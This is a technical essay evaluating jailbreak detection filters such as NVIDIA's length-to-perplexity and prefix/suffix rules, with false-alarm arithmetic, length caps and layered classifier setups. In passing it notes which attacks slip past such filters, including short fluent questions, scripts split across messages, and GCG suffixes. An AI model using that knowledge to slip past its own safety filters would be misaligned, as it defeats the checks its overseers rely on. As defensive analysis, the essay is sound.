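Many people try jailbreaks without posting them on a forum or entering a contest. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025) reports a survey in which 168 men and 60 women said they had tried to jailbreak a chatbot. Judging by the percentages in the paper, that is about a quarter of the chatbot users surveyed. Their reasons included curiosity about the limits, entertainment and wanting information that the chatbot had refused to give. The answers do not show how long the attempts were or how people worded them.

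Some attackers also avoid attention. Shen and colleagues found Discord users who asked others not to post their prompts publicly, to avoid detection. People planning serious harm have a similar reason to avoid a service that publishes its logs. Their prompts could be longer or shorter than those in public datasets.

Short, fluent jailbreaks are especially easy to miss. Many of the ordinary-sounding questions that Addepalli and colleagues tested contain no language that a toxicity classifier would flag. If someone typed one into a public chatbot and got a harmful answer in neutral prose, no forum tag or toxicity score would mark the conversation as a jailbreak. Researchers would have to read a random sample of all conversations to find such cases, and the sample would have to be very large because jailbreaks are rare.

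Until someone does that, the detection rate of a length filter on known jailbreaks may be badly misleading. Suppose people make 1,000 attempts, 300 long scripts and 700 short questions, and researchers identify 90% of the scripts but only 10% of the questions. Their dataset then contains 270 scripts and 70 questions. A filter that flags every script and no questions would detect 79% of the attempts in the dataset, but only 30% of all 1,000 attempts.

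## False alarms on ordinary prompts

Nearly all the prompts that reach a filter are benign, so even a low false positive rate can produce more false alarms than correct alarms. NVIDIA publishes detection and false positive rates for the two jailbreak detection rules in its NeMo Guardrails library. An operator can use these rates to estimate how many ordinary users each rule would affect.

### The length-to-perplexity rule

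This rule flags a prompt when its length divided by its perplexity exceeds 89.79. NVIDIA tested it on jailbreaks from collections including AdvBench, ToxicChat and JailbreakChat, and on non-jailbreak prompts from the same collections and 1,000 ordinary instructions from the Dolly-15k dataset. At the default setting, the rule caught 31.19% of the jailbreaks and flagged 7.44% of the non-jailbreak prompts.

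The default threshold is the mean ratio among the jailbreaks and was not tuned for the best trade-off. A few very high ratios pull that mean well above the median, so fewer than a third of the jailbreaks exceed it. NVIDIA also gives the quartiles for both groups, which show roughly how other thresholds would perform. Where the quartiles don't determine a figure exactly, the table gives its possible range.

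| Threshold | Jailbreaks caught | Other prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 2.40 | at least 75% | 50% |
| 12.90 | 75% | 25% to 50% |
| 18.78 | 50% to 75% | 25% |
| 47.32 | 50% | 7% to 25% |
| 89.79 (default) | 31% | 7% |
| 116.94 | 25% | 7% or less |

Raising the threshold enough to remove every false alarm in NVIDIA's data would make the rule miss every jailbreak. The highest ratio, 3,418.62, came from a prompt that wasn't a jailbreak, while no jailbreak scored above 1,380.55.

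The published rates may make the rule look slightly worse than it is. When NVIDIA inspected the false positives, it found some mislabelled examples, so part of the 7.44% may have been real jailbreaks. The detection rate may also be too low if NVIDIA counted AdvBench's plainly worded requests as jailbreaks, since many of them would have been too short to trigger the rule.

The inspection also found a substantial number of "system-like prompts". A system prompt typically gives a model a role and a list of rules, such as how to greet customers and which subjects to avoid. A developer may paste one into a chatbot to get help with the wording, and some programs send their instructions in the user message. Many jailbreak scripts also assign a role and list rules, so they can match system prompts in length and fluency.

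The prompt length that triggers the rule depends on the unit of length, which NVIDIA's documentation doesn't specify. The most likely unit is characters. According to NVIDIA's reference page, the function receives the prompt as a Python string, and Python's standard length function counts the characters in a string. If the rule counts characters, English prose with a perplexity of 20 would trigger it at about 1,800 characters, or 320 words, the length of a detailed email. If it counts tokens, the same prose would need about 1,800 tokens.

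### The prefix and suffix rule

NVIDIA's other rule computes the perplexity of the beginning and end of a prompt and flags the prompt if either exceeds 1,845.65. NVIDIA reports that this rule caught 49 of 50 GCG-style prompts and flagged only 0.04% of non-jailbreak prompts.

NVIDIA set the threshold at the second-lowest perplexity among those same 50 prompts, so the detection figure was certain in advance. If the 50 were a random sample of GCG prompts, the rule would catch roughly 96% of new ones on average, with only a 5% chance of a rate below 91%. The larger uncertainty is whether an attacker's suffixes would resemble the sample, since a different search or target model may produce text that is less strange.

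The 0.04% false positive rate may be based on very few prompts. *Improved Large Language Model Jailbreak Detection via Pretrained Embeddings* (Galinkin and Sablotny, 2025) reports that ToxicChat has 10,164 entries. If NVIDIA's non-jailbreak set had about 11,000 prompts, 0.04% would be four prompts, and the true rate could plausibly be between 0.01% and 0.09%. Even 0.09% would be far below the rate for the length-to-perplexity rule.

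The false alarm rate is low partly because the rule skips prompts of 20 words or fewer, including one-word replies and short messages with typos. The rule therefore also misses any suffix attack that short.

### When jailbreaks are rare

Suppose that a service receives 100,000 prompts, of which 100 are jailbreaks. The table applies NVIDIA's rates to them.

| Rule | Jailbreaks caught | Benign prompts flagged | Share of alarms that are correct |
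|---|---|---|---|
| Length-to-perplexity | 31 | about 7,430 | 0.4% |
| Prefix and suffix, if all 100 are suffix attacks | 98 | about 40 | 71% |
| Prefix and suffix, if only one is a suffix attack | 1 | about 40 | 2% |

A reviewer would have to read about 240 prompts flagged by the length-to-perplexity rule to find one jailbreak. The prefix and suffix rule produces few enough alarms for a person to read them all, but its precision depends on how many attackers use suffixes, and few people seem to, judging by logged conversations.

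Jailbreaks may be more common than one in 1,000. ToxicChat labels 226 of its 10,164 entries (2.2%) as jailbreaks, although Galinkin and Sablotny put the real number slightly lower. If 2.2% of prompts were jailbreaks, about 9% of the alarms from the length-to-perplexity rule would be correct. ToxicChat contains many other undesirable prompts, so it probably overstates how common jailbreaks are on an ordinary service.

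These two researchers, who work at NVIDIA, warn that a high false positive rate can badly damage a system's usability. *Using Jailbreak Detection Heuristics*, an NVIDIA guide for developers, adds the two rules to a chatbot that answers questions about company policy. When either rule flags a prompt, the chatbot replies "I'm sorry, I can't respond to that" and doesn't pass the prompt to the model. After a false alarm, the developer can find out from the logs that the filter was responsible, but the user gets no explanation and may conclude that the subject is forbidden.

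The guide also tests a benign prompt, "What can you help me with?", and the filter lets it through. This prompt could not have caused a false alarm because it is too short to trigger either rule. To learn how the filter treats real users, a developer would also need to test it on users' longest messages.

Users whose prompts pass still have to wait for the check. NVIDIA timed it on ten prompts of 5 to 2,048 tokens. Running on a separate server, the check took an average of 115 milliseconds with a graphics processor and about two seconds without one. If the server fails, the filter lets every request through to the model unchecked.

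### Which prompts trigger which rule

The two rules flag very different kinds of benign prompt. The measurements in the table are invented, except for the misspelt film sentence, whose GPT-2 perplexity comes from the study of character-level attacks.

| Benign prompt | Characters | Perplexity | Length ÷ perplexity | Rule triggered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "This film is goodd" | 18 | 1,045 | 0.02 | Neither |
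| A pasted news article | 6,000 | 20 | 300 | Length-to-perplexity |
| Instructions for a customer-support bot | 2,500 | 15 | 167 | Length-to-perplexity |
| A page of tidy, repetitive code | 3,000 | 8 | 375 | Length-to-perplexity |
| A list of 60 product codes | 600 | 2,500 | 0.24 | Prefix and suffix |

#### Pasted documents and role-play

A request to summarize or proofread a text includes the text itself, so the prompt is long and, if the text is well written, predictable. NVIDIA considers the length-to-perplexity rule generally safe for simple question answering and retrieval-aided generation, in which a program finds relevant documents and gives them to the model with the question. That is plausible if the filter scores only the user's question. If it also scores the retrieved documents, even a ten-word question could trigger the rule.

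Role-play is another common source of long, fluent prompts. *State of AI* (2026) analyses traffic on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to models from many companies. It classes about 52% of the tokens handled by open models as role-play, most of it games and fiction. A player who describes a character, a setting and the rules of a game may write a prompt as long and fluent as a jailbreak persona. On a service built for such games, the length-to-perplexity rule would flag prompts from some of the most engaged customers.

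#### Code and mathematics

The warning about code and mathematics in Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* doesn't apply to all technical text. In tests reported in *SelfGrader* (2026), a perplexity filter flagged no prompts from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, or HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. GSM8K problems are mostly plain English with a few numbers, and HumanEval tasks combine tidy Python with an English description, so both are much easier to predict than a server log full of identifiers. A lenient threshold could also explain why the filter flagged none of them.

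The filter in *SelfGrader* also flagged nothing from OR-Bench, a set of harmless requests that sound harmful. This is an advantage of surface signals. Someone who asks how a poison works because they're writing a crime novel or worried about a pet won't trigger a perplexity filter just because of the subject.

NVIDIA warns that both of its rules will produce significantly more false positives on code. Strange code probably triggers the prefix and suffix rule because it is hard to predict. The length-to-perplexity rule probably flags long, regular code. Indentation, repeated lines and standard phrases are easy to predict, so a long program may have a low perplexity and therefore a high ratio.

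#### Other languages

NVIDIA gives the same warning for text in languages other than English, and both rules use GPT-2, which was trained mainly on English. Text in an unfamiliar language can have a very high perplexity, or a very low one if the tokeniser breaks each letter into pieces. If every letter becomes two tokens with penalties of 0.2 and 2.4, the average is 1.3 and the perplexity is about 3.7, so a message of only 330 characters triggers the length-to-perplexity rule.

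English accounts for 82.87% of the tokens in *State of AI*, so about one token in six comes from text that NVIDIA did not design these rules for. The share of users who write in other languages is probably a little smaller, because the same message often takes more tokens in another language than in English. The n-gram filter's results in French and Finnish show that a threshold set on English can fail badly in other languages.

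#### Misspellings and very short phrases

Very short phrases and misspellings cause false alarms mainly in filters that use a plain perplexity threshold with no minimum length, which is why the film sentence triggers neither of NVIDIA's rules. A filter that scores short windows of text could still flag the words around a misspelling in a long message. People who write in a second language or have dyslexia would then get more false alarms than others.

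#### Why one average can mislead

An overall false positive rate doesn't show these differences between users. A rate of 7.44% could mean that everyone occasionally gets an unexplained refusal, or that a small group gets one almost every time. The second is more likely for the length-to-perplexity rule, because people who paste documents tend to do so repeatedly. An operator who counts affected users as well as flagged prompts would notice such a group sooner.

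A narrow choice of benign test prompts can hide a defence's weaknesses. *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (2025) compares several kinds of safeguard on a range of benign datasets. One defence, SmoothLLM, performed poorly on benign prompts, a weakness its original evaluation had not shown. The paper recommends testing on a broad set of datasets.

### How long ordinary prompts have become

Operators often set a perplexity threshold by scoring a set of safe prompts and choosing the value that flags an acceptable share of them, such as 1%, as *DecipherGuard* (2025) describes. The false positive rate then stays near 1% only while ordinary prompts resemble the ones in that set. On many services, they no longer closely resemble them in length.

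Older datasets contain mostly short prompts. *Depth-adaptive Inference of Looped Language Models via Continuous Depth Batching* (2026) measures the length of prompts from Alpaca, a set of training instructions, and ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations that users shared. For ShareGPT, it counts only the first message of each conversation.

*A Year in LLM Serving* (Nixon, Durbin and colleagues, 2026) analysed 6.12 billion requests handled between April 2025 and April 2026 by a platform that runs models for other people's software. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) recorded how 43 developers used the coding agents Claude Code and Codex between September 2025 and June 2026. These agents work through a programming task by calling a model repeatedly, reading files or running commands between calls.

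| Data | Typical input in tokens |
|---|---|
| Alpaca instructions | mean 18 |
| First messages in ShareGPT | mean 267 |
| OpenRouter requests, late 2025 | mean over 6,000 |
| Requests in Nixon and colleagues' data | mean about 5,850 |
| Model calls in Zhu and colleagues' data | median about 119,000 of history and 875 appended |

The mean for Nixon and colleagues' data is the total number of input tokens divided by the number of requests. This row isn't directly comparable with those for Alpaca and ShareGPT, which contain single messages. A request to a model usually also includes the operator's instructions, the earlier conversation and any documents or program output, so the table doesn't show that people now type 300 times as much.

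The evidence for growth over time is also uneven. On OpenRouter, the average prompt grew from about 1,500 tokens to more than 6,000. *State of AI* describes the period as the past year in its text, but a chart caption says it started in early 2024. Programming requests, which often exceeded 20,000 tokens, drove the increase. Their share of all tokens rose from about 11% in early 2025 to more than half by late in the year, while prompts in other categories stayed roughly the same length.

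Nixon and colleagues found that the median input stayed in the thousands of tokens and was broadly stable from month to month, although people who joined the platform later sent longer prompts than those who joined earlier. An operator therefore can't assume everyone's prompts are growing. An old length threshold may still work on a general chatbot with no programming tools, but it could fail within weeks on a service that adds a coding agent.

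A request of 6,000 tokens is long enough to trigger NVIDIA's length-to-perplexity rule, whether the rule measures length in tokens or characters. At a perplexity of 20, the ratio is 300 in tokens and about 1,440 in characters, assuming 4.8 characters per token. To stay below the threshold, the request would need a perplexity above 67 if length is measured in tokens, or above 320 if it is measured in characters, which is unusual for English prose. The rule would therefore flag most well-written requests of this length.

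With windowed perplexity, false alarms become more likely as prompts get longer. To flag no more than 1% of benign 119,000-token prompts, an operator who scores 10-token chunks could allow a false alarm in only about one chunk in 1.2 million, if chunks trigger the filter independently. The perplexity threshold needed to achieve that rate would be so high that the filter would miss many suffixes.

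The operator can avoid much of this by scoring only the newest text. In Zhu and colleagues' data, that would reduce the median length from about 119,000 tokens to 875. But about 89% of the calls began with a tool result, such as a file or command output, rather than a developer's message. The filter would mostly be scoring code and logs, which are among the texts most likely to cause false alarms.

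False alarms also add up over a task. The agents averaged 8.8 model calls per developer request. If a filter wrongly flagged 7.44% of calls independently, it would interrupt about half of nine-call tasks. An agent might recover from some interruptions by trying again, but resending the same text would produce the same score.

### Length caps

The simplest way to use length is to reject any prompt above a fixed size, which needs no perplexity model. A 500-token cap would stop the average jailbreak script that Shen and colleagues collected, which was 555 tokens long, but it would not stop the short questions that Addepalli and colleagues tested or the average GCG prompt in the same study.

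How many ordinary prompts a length cap rejects depends on the service. An operator who wanted to reject only 1% of first messages like those in ShareGPT would set the cap at 3,264 tokens, but the average request on OpenRouter is nearly twice that long. Some people also have good reasons to send as much text as a model can take. *Mitigating the Carbon Footprint of Chatbots as Consumers* (2025) describes conversations that reached a limit of 8,192 tokens with the first message, possibly because the users wanted a summary or an analysis of code.

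A user whose text exceeds the length cap can split it. With a cap of 2,000 tokens, a 6,000-token contract needs at least four messages, because the question also takes up space. If the service keeps the earlier messages, the model eventually sees the whole contract, and the cap has only made more work for the user. An attacker could also send a long script in pieces. If the service discards the earlier messages, the script no longer works, but the model also can't detect a contradiction between a clause on page one and another on page nine.

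Capping the length of the whole conversation closes that gap but also affects people who never send a long message, because the number of tokens grows with every exchange. Most conversations in the carbon-footprint study ended after 15 to 20 interactions, so a low cap could cut off a normal conversation before it was finished.

Summarising the text first causes other problems. A tenant who summarises a lease to ask whether it allows a dog may leave out the exception that answers the question, because it didn't seem important. A summary of a program is of little use for finding a bug, which may be a single wrong character. The service could have a model write the summary, but that model would have to read the long text and would need protection too. Cutting off the end of a long prompt without telling the user may be worse than rejecting it, because the answer can look complete although the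 model read only part of the document.

Operators also have reasons unrelated to jailbreaks to limit input length. Nixon and colleagues found that the wait for the first word of a reply grows mainly with the length of the input. Filters that use a language model also have an input limit, which is 1,024 tokens for GPT-2. *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* notes that splitting longer prompts into chunks makes a filter slower. Capping prompts at 1,024 tokens would avoid the extra passes, but the average request on OpenRouter is about six times that long.

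A length cap makes most sense where long messages have no obvious purpose. The chatbot in NVIDIA's guide answers questions about company policies and benefits, and employees rarely need more than 300 words to ask one. The same cap would reject many legitimate requests on a service for reviewing contracts or debugging programs.

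## Using surface signals alongside classifiers that read meaning

Some detectors go beyond the surface of a prompt and analyze what the request means, what the model answers, or what happens inside the model as it processes the text. An operator who runs one of these may still benefit from a length or perplexity rule, depending on which jailbreak prompts each detector misses and how the operator combines the two.

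### Detectors that use the text of the request

An embedding model converts a text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings. Galinkin and Sablotny used 768-number embeddings of prompts to train a random forest, a classifier that combines the predictions of many decision trees (here, 100). Their dataset had 17,085 prompts, including 1,580 jailbreaks, and they held out a fifth for testing. They say jailbreaks and other prompts contain much the same words and word sequences but have different embeddings. NVIDIA offers this classifier in NeMo Guardrails alongside the length and perplexity rules. The table compares it with PromptGuard, a small classifier that Meta released openly.

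| Test data | Forest: jailbreaks caught | Forest: other prompts flagged | PromptGuard: jailbreaks caught | PromptGuard: other prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The researchers' own test set | 78.1% | 0.9% | 87.8% | 19.7% |
| JailbreakHub | 95.7% | 0.4% | 95.5% | 50.7% |
| ToxicChat | 18.7% | 0.2% | 81.3% | 2.0% |

JailbreakHub is the forum collection by Shen and colleagues, which also supplied most of the forest's training data. If the forest had seen four fifths of those jailbreaks in training and learned them all, and it caught 78% of the rest, it would score 95.6%, almost exactly the reported figure. The other two rows are probably a better guide to new prompts. On ToxicChat, a set of messages to a public chatbot, the published rates correspond to 17 of 91 jailbreaks caught and 12 false alarms among about 5,000 other prompts.

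People keep revising their jailbreak scripts, so a classifier trained once may miss later versions. Piet and colleagues tested this on 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign prompts from 2023, using a three-billion-parameter language model as the classifier. When they trained it only on the first month of data, it caught 95.8% of the jailbreaks at a false positive rate of 0.1%. When they retrained it every week on its own predictions, it caught 99.7%, the same as when they retrained it on correct labels. But 3,000 of the jailbreaks came from 76 scripts, each combined with many different harmful requests, so the test mostly measures how well the classifier recognises known scripts and gradual revisions of them.

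Retraining the classifier on its own labels works only while new jailbreaks resemble old ones. If it labels an entirely new kind of jailbreak as benign, the next version is trained on that mistake. GCG prompts were absent from the training data, and the classifier caught only 12% of them. A perplexity rule could fill this gap, since such rules are best at detecting unmodified GCG suffixes.

A third kind of detector scores a message on a few features that a person can understand. *Detecting Jailbreak Attempts in Clinical Training LLMs Through Automated Linguistic Feature Extraction* used 2,302 messages from medical students to a simulated patient. Six people rated each message for professionalism, medical relevance, ethical behaviour and distraction from the task. The researchers trained language models to predict these ratings, then trained a random forest to classify messages from the four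 predicted scores. On 281 messages from 11 held-out conversations, the random forest caught 82.0% of the jailbreaks with a precision of 74.6%. Those figures imply that it caught 50 of 61 jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 17 of 220 other messages, a false positive rate of 7.7%.

The study counts unprofessional and off-task messages as jailbreaks, so its detection rate is weak evidence of how well the method catches requests for dangerous information. But the method doesn't depend on a message being long or oddly worded, since a short, polite question unrelated to medicine can still score low on relevance. This works because the service has a narrow purpose, and a general chatbot has no comparable standard of relevance.

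### Detectors that use the model's reaction

Before a model writes the first token of its answer, it gives every candidate token a probability. In *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!*, Chen, Xia and colleagues (2025) found that the highest of these probabilities tends to be lower after a jailbreak prompt than after a benign one. They widened the gap by putting a short instruction, such as "You are a good Assistant", before the prompt. They also divided the model's raw scores by a number called the temperature before converting them to probabilities, because some models give their top first token a probability near 1 whatever the prompt.

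The temperature can change which of two prompts looks more suspicious. Suppose three candidate tokens have raw scores of 10, 9 and 1 after the first prompt, and 10, 8 and 8 after the second. At a temperature of 1, the top probabilities are 0.73 and 0.79, so the model is less confident after the first prompt. At a temperature of 2, they are 0.62 and 0.58, so the model is less confident after the second.

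The researchers compared this method with perplexity on six open models from 2023. The table gives the range of AUROC, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Jailbreak prompts | Perplexity | First-token confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written, setting helpfulness against refusal training | 0.49–0.53 | 0.80–0.97 |
| Hand-written, in forms that safety training covered poorly | 0.68–0.69 | 0.79–0.95 |
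| AutoDAN | 0.70–0.82 | 0.75–0.96 |
| Cipher | 0.01–0.03 | 0.82–0.99 |

Perplexity is useless for detecting readable jailbreak prompts, but the model's own reaction to them is informative. Chen and colleagues report that their method, which uses this reaction, does slightly worse than perplexity on unreadable GCG prompts. The two signals have different weaknesses, which is a good reason to combine them.

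The Cipher row shows that low perplexity can also be a useful signal. Cipher prompts follow a fixed format with worked examples, so they had lower perplexity than nearly all the benign prompts. A filter that flags low perplexity would have had an AUROC of at least 0.97. But an operator would have to know about the format in advance, and the same filter would fail on GCG.

Checking first-token confidence also adds little time. Answering a set of benign prompts took 394 seconds without a detector, 396 with this one and 412 with a perplexity check. But the AUROC figures for first-token confidence don't measure its detection rate at a false positive rate that users would tolerate.

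*Detection of Adversarial Prompts with Model Predictive Entropy* (Rubenbauer, Steindl and colleagues, 2026) measures how uncertain the model is about each of the first ten tokens of its answer, giving more weight to tokens that matter to the meaning. On three Llama 3 models, recall was between 98% and 100%, but precision was 53% to 72%. The paper sets the threshold at the 75th percentile of scores for benign prompts, so a quarter of benign prompts exceed it by design. On Vicuna, which has weaker safety training, recall fell to 33%.

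Other detectors examine the model's internal state. Each layer of a model represents the prompt as a new set of numbers. In *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, Kadali and Papalexakis (2026) trained small classifiers on these numbers in eight open models, and the classifiers separated jailbreak from benign prompts well in all of them. In a version of Llama 3.1 8B with its safety training removed, they then skipped the layers that showed the strongest signs of a jailbreak, which stopped 78 of 100 jailbreaks and spoiled the answers to six of 100 benign prompts. These figures measure the effect of skipping layers, so they aren't detection and false positive rates. The training and test jailbreaks came from the same original collection, and neither set included GCG.

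*Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that doesn't need jailbreak examples for training. It records which benign reference prompts lie closest to a new prompt in each layer of the model, and flags the prompt if these neighbours change unusually from layer to layer. On Llama 2 7B, it caught 95% of jailbreaks and flagged 5% of ordinary benign prompts. Such methods require access to the model's internals, which companies that sell access to a model don't usually give their customers. The two methods based on the answer need output probabilities, which are more widely available.

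### A surface filter as a gate or in parallel

Suppose that an operator has a good classifier but finds it expensive to run on every prompt. A surface filter can act as a gate, so that only the prompts it flags go to the classifier. A prompt is then refused only if both detectors flag it. Alternatively, the two can run in parallel, with either one able to cause a refusal. The shares of prompts refused are

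gate: P(both flag)

parallel: P(filter flags) + P(classifier flags) − P(both flag)

and the formulas hold for jailbreaks and benign prompts alike.

The table applies them to 100,000 prompts, including 100 jailbreaks, none of which has an adversarial suffix. The surface filters are NVIDIA's two rules, with the published rates from the earlier base-rate example. The hypothetical classifier catches 90% of jailbreaks and flags 1% of benign prompts, independently of the rules.

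| Arrangement | Jailbreaks caught | Benign prompts refused | Prompts the classifier checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 90 | about 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Length-to-perplexity rule as a gate | 28 | about 75 | about 7,500 |
| Length-to-perplexity rule in parallel | 93 | about 8,400 | 100,000 |
| Prefix and suffix rule in parallel | 90 | about 1,040 | 100,000 |

Running the classifier only on prompts that the rule flags reduces its work by more than 90% and nearly eliminates false alarms, but it also misses most jailbreaks. The rule detects about 31% of jailbreaks and the rest never reach the classifier, so the whole system can't detect more than about 31%, even with a perfect classifier. The cap may be lower still for fluent prompts. In Pratap and colleagues' audit, the perplexity filter flagged none of the 100 fluent jailbreaks, so using it as the gate would have kept all of them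 from the classifier.

Lowering the gate's threshold has limited benefit. In NVIDIA's data, a threshold ratio of 2.40 catches at least three quarters of the jailbreaks, but half of the other prompts also exceed it. The operator would save only about half of the classifier's work and could still miss up to a quarter of the jailbreaks.

Running a surface filter in parallel with the classifier can't reduce the number of jailbreaks caught. In this example, the length-to-perplexity rule catches three more but causes about 7,400 more refusals for ordinary users. The figure of three assumes that the rule and the classifier detect jailbreaks independently. If the classifier already catches every long script that the rule flags, the rule adds only false alarms.

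The prefix and suffix rule is a better addition to the classifier because it rarely flags benign prompts. Suppose ten of the 100 jailbreaks were GCG prompts and the classifier caught only 12% of those, as the one Piet and colleagues retrained did. The classifier alone would catch about 82 jailbreaks. Running the rule in parallel would raise the total to about 91 and add about 40 false alarms. If nobody used suffixes, the rule would add those false alarms without catching more jailbreaks, but that is a small drawback for protection against a known weakness.

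Piet and colleagues added a second detector to their classifier, one that tests how the model responds to a prompt rather than the prompt's surface features. It takes prompts that drew a harmful answer, replaces the request in each with ten other harmful requests, and flags the prompt if the model answers enough of those too. The combination caught 99.9% of jailbreaks at a false positive rate of 1.1%, compared with 99.8% at 1% for the classifier alone. The second detector found three quarters of the successful jailbreaks that the classifier missed, but there were very few of these. On a service with one jailbreak per 1,000 prompts, each additional detection would come with about 1,000 more false alarms. The second detector did much better on GCG, where it caught 59% of the prompts.

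A fair test of adding a surface rule to a classifier must also consider the simpler option of lowering the classifier's threshold so that it flags more prompts. Suppose the surface rule adds 40 false alarms. If lowering the threshold would catch as many additional jailbreaks for the same number of false alarms, the rule is unnecessary. That seems unlikely for suffix attacks, because a classifier that mislabels them as benign may score them far below any usable threshold.

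### Closer inspection instead of refusal

An operator can also run the classifier on every prompt and use the surface filter only to select prompts for an additional check, such as a larger classifier or a human reviewer. Prompts that the filter misses still go through the normal classifier, which may catch them. A false alarm uses some computing time and may cause a short delay, but the user still gets an answer if the second check finds nothing wrong.

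In the 100,000-prompt example, the length-to-perplexity rule would send about 7,400 benign prompts to a second check. If that check wrongly refused 5% of them, about 370 benign prompts would be refused, compared with 7,400 if the rule refused prompts directly. The rule only helps catch jailbreaks that the first classifier misses, the rule flags and the second check recognises. It doesn't help with short, fluent jailbreaks, because it doesn't flag them.

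Anthropic has published figures for a system that escalates suspicious conversations in this way, though without a surface filter. *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes the system, in which a classifier that needs little compute checks every conversation and passes suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier. Anthropic's earlier classifiers, described in *Constitutional Classifiers*, raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 conversations from Claude.ai, or about 19 conversations. They also increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%.

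In one version of the system, about 10% of traffic reached the second stage. Most of these flagged conversations continued normally, whereas a filter that refused all of them would have been unusable. The first classifier cost about a third as much to run as the second on the same traffic, but it handled all the traffic, so it accounted for 77% of the total cost (0.33 out of 0.33 + 0.10).

In this arrangement, the second stage checks only the prompts that the first stage flags, so a jailbreak that the first stage misses gets through. Anthropic's researchers therefore set the first stage's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks from earlier red-teaming. NVIDIA's length-to-perplexity rule would have to flag far more than 10% of ordinary prompts to catch that share of attacks.

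The final version uses a linear probe as its first stage. A probe is a simple formula applied to numbers the model already computes while handling a conversation, so it adds very little computation. The second stage combines a probe with a separate classifier, and the researchers found that the combination did better than either alone because the two pick up different signals. When the system scored live traffic without acting on its verdicts, it flagged 0.05%. Some of those may have been real attacks, so the false positive rate could be lower. But the classifiers detect only content related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which few conversations touch on. A detector for every kind of jailbreak would probably lead to more refusals.

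The system also judges the answer together with the question. Red-teamers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 queries when separate classifiers judged the question and the answer, and two in 226,000 when one classifier judged both together. The second rate is less than half the first, but with only 15 weaknesses in total, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in four. In more than 1,700 hours of testing the final version, nobody found a single method that got it to answer all eight test questions in as much detail as an unprotected model.

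### Whether trained classifiers rely on length and style themselves

A classifier that processes the whole text may still rely on length or style if those separate jailbreaks from benign prompts in its training data. In Piet and colleagues' data, the jailbreaks are mostly scripts from forums and the benign prompts are ordinary chat messages. The researchers left out benign prompts from the forums because most were for role-play or world-building and didn't represent typical use. This made the benign set more realistic, but it also removed the benign prompts that most resemble jailbreak scripts. A classifier could do well on the remaining data by learning that long, scripted prompts are jailbreaks.

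PromptGuard's results seem to be an example of this. It flagged 2.0% of the non-jailbreak prompts in ToxicChat but 50.7% of those in JailbreakHub, most of which are long prompts that people shared for others to reuse. Three other detectors that Galinkin and Sablotny tested show the same pattern, including GPT-3.5 as a judge, whose false positive rate rose from 34% to 72%. Some of these false alarms may be real jailbreaks, since Piet and colleagues found JailbreakHub's labels unreliable. Galinkin and Sablotny's random forest had a low false positive rate, but this isn't good evidence against the pattern because they trained it on many of the same prompts.

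Classifiers that read a model's internal representations may still rely on surface style. Kadali and Papalexakis found that jailbreak and benign prompts were easy to separate in the early layers, and they suggest that the model encodes adversarial intent soon after it takes in the text. But they also say that early layers capture local patterns of syntax and that meaning emerges in deeper layers. We would therefore also expect early separation if the classifier mainly detected the style of a role-play script.

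Two studies tested whether alarming words alone mislead a detector. Zhang and colleagues used harmless questions that contain words associated with crime or violence, such as "What is Harry Potter's criminal history?" Their detector flagged only 2% of these, compared with 5% of ordinary benign prompts. Rubenbauer and colleagues ran their method on 200 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, 200 plainly harmful ones and 200 jailbreaks. The F1 scores for jailbreaks on the three Llama 3 models were between 0.77 and 0.82, similar to those in their first test, which used everyday benign prompts.

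Neither test holds length fixed. If the harmless questions were shorter than the jailbreaks, a detector that relied on length would also have passed. A stricter test would pair each jailbreak with a harmless prompt of the same length and similar perplexity. Alshaalan and Rodrigues matched prompts this way, but only on perplexity. If the detection rate fell sharply on the matched pairs, that would mean the classifier had been relying on surface signals.

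The result would also help an operator decide whether to keep a length rule. If the classifier already treats long, scripted prompts as suspicious, the rule adds little, and both would wrongly flag the same role-players and prompt writers. If the classifier doesn't rely on length, the rule may catch a few scripts that the classifier misses, but it will still raise false alarms, so it is better used to select prompts for closer inspection than to refuse them.
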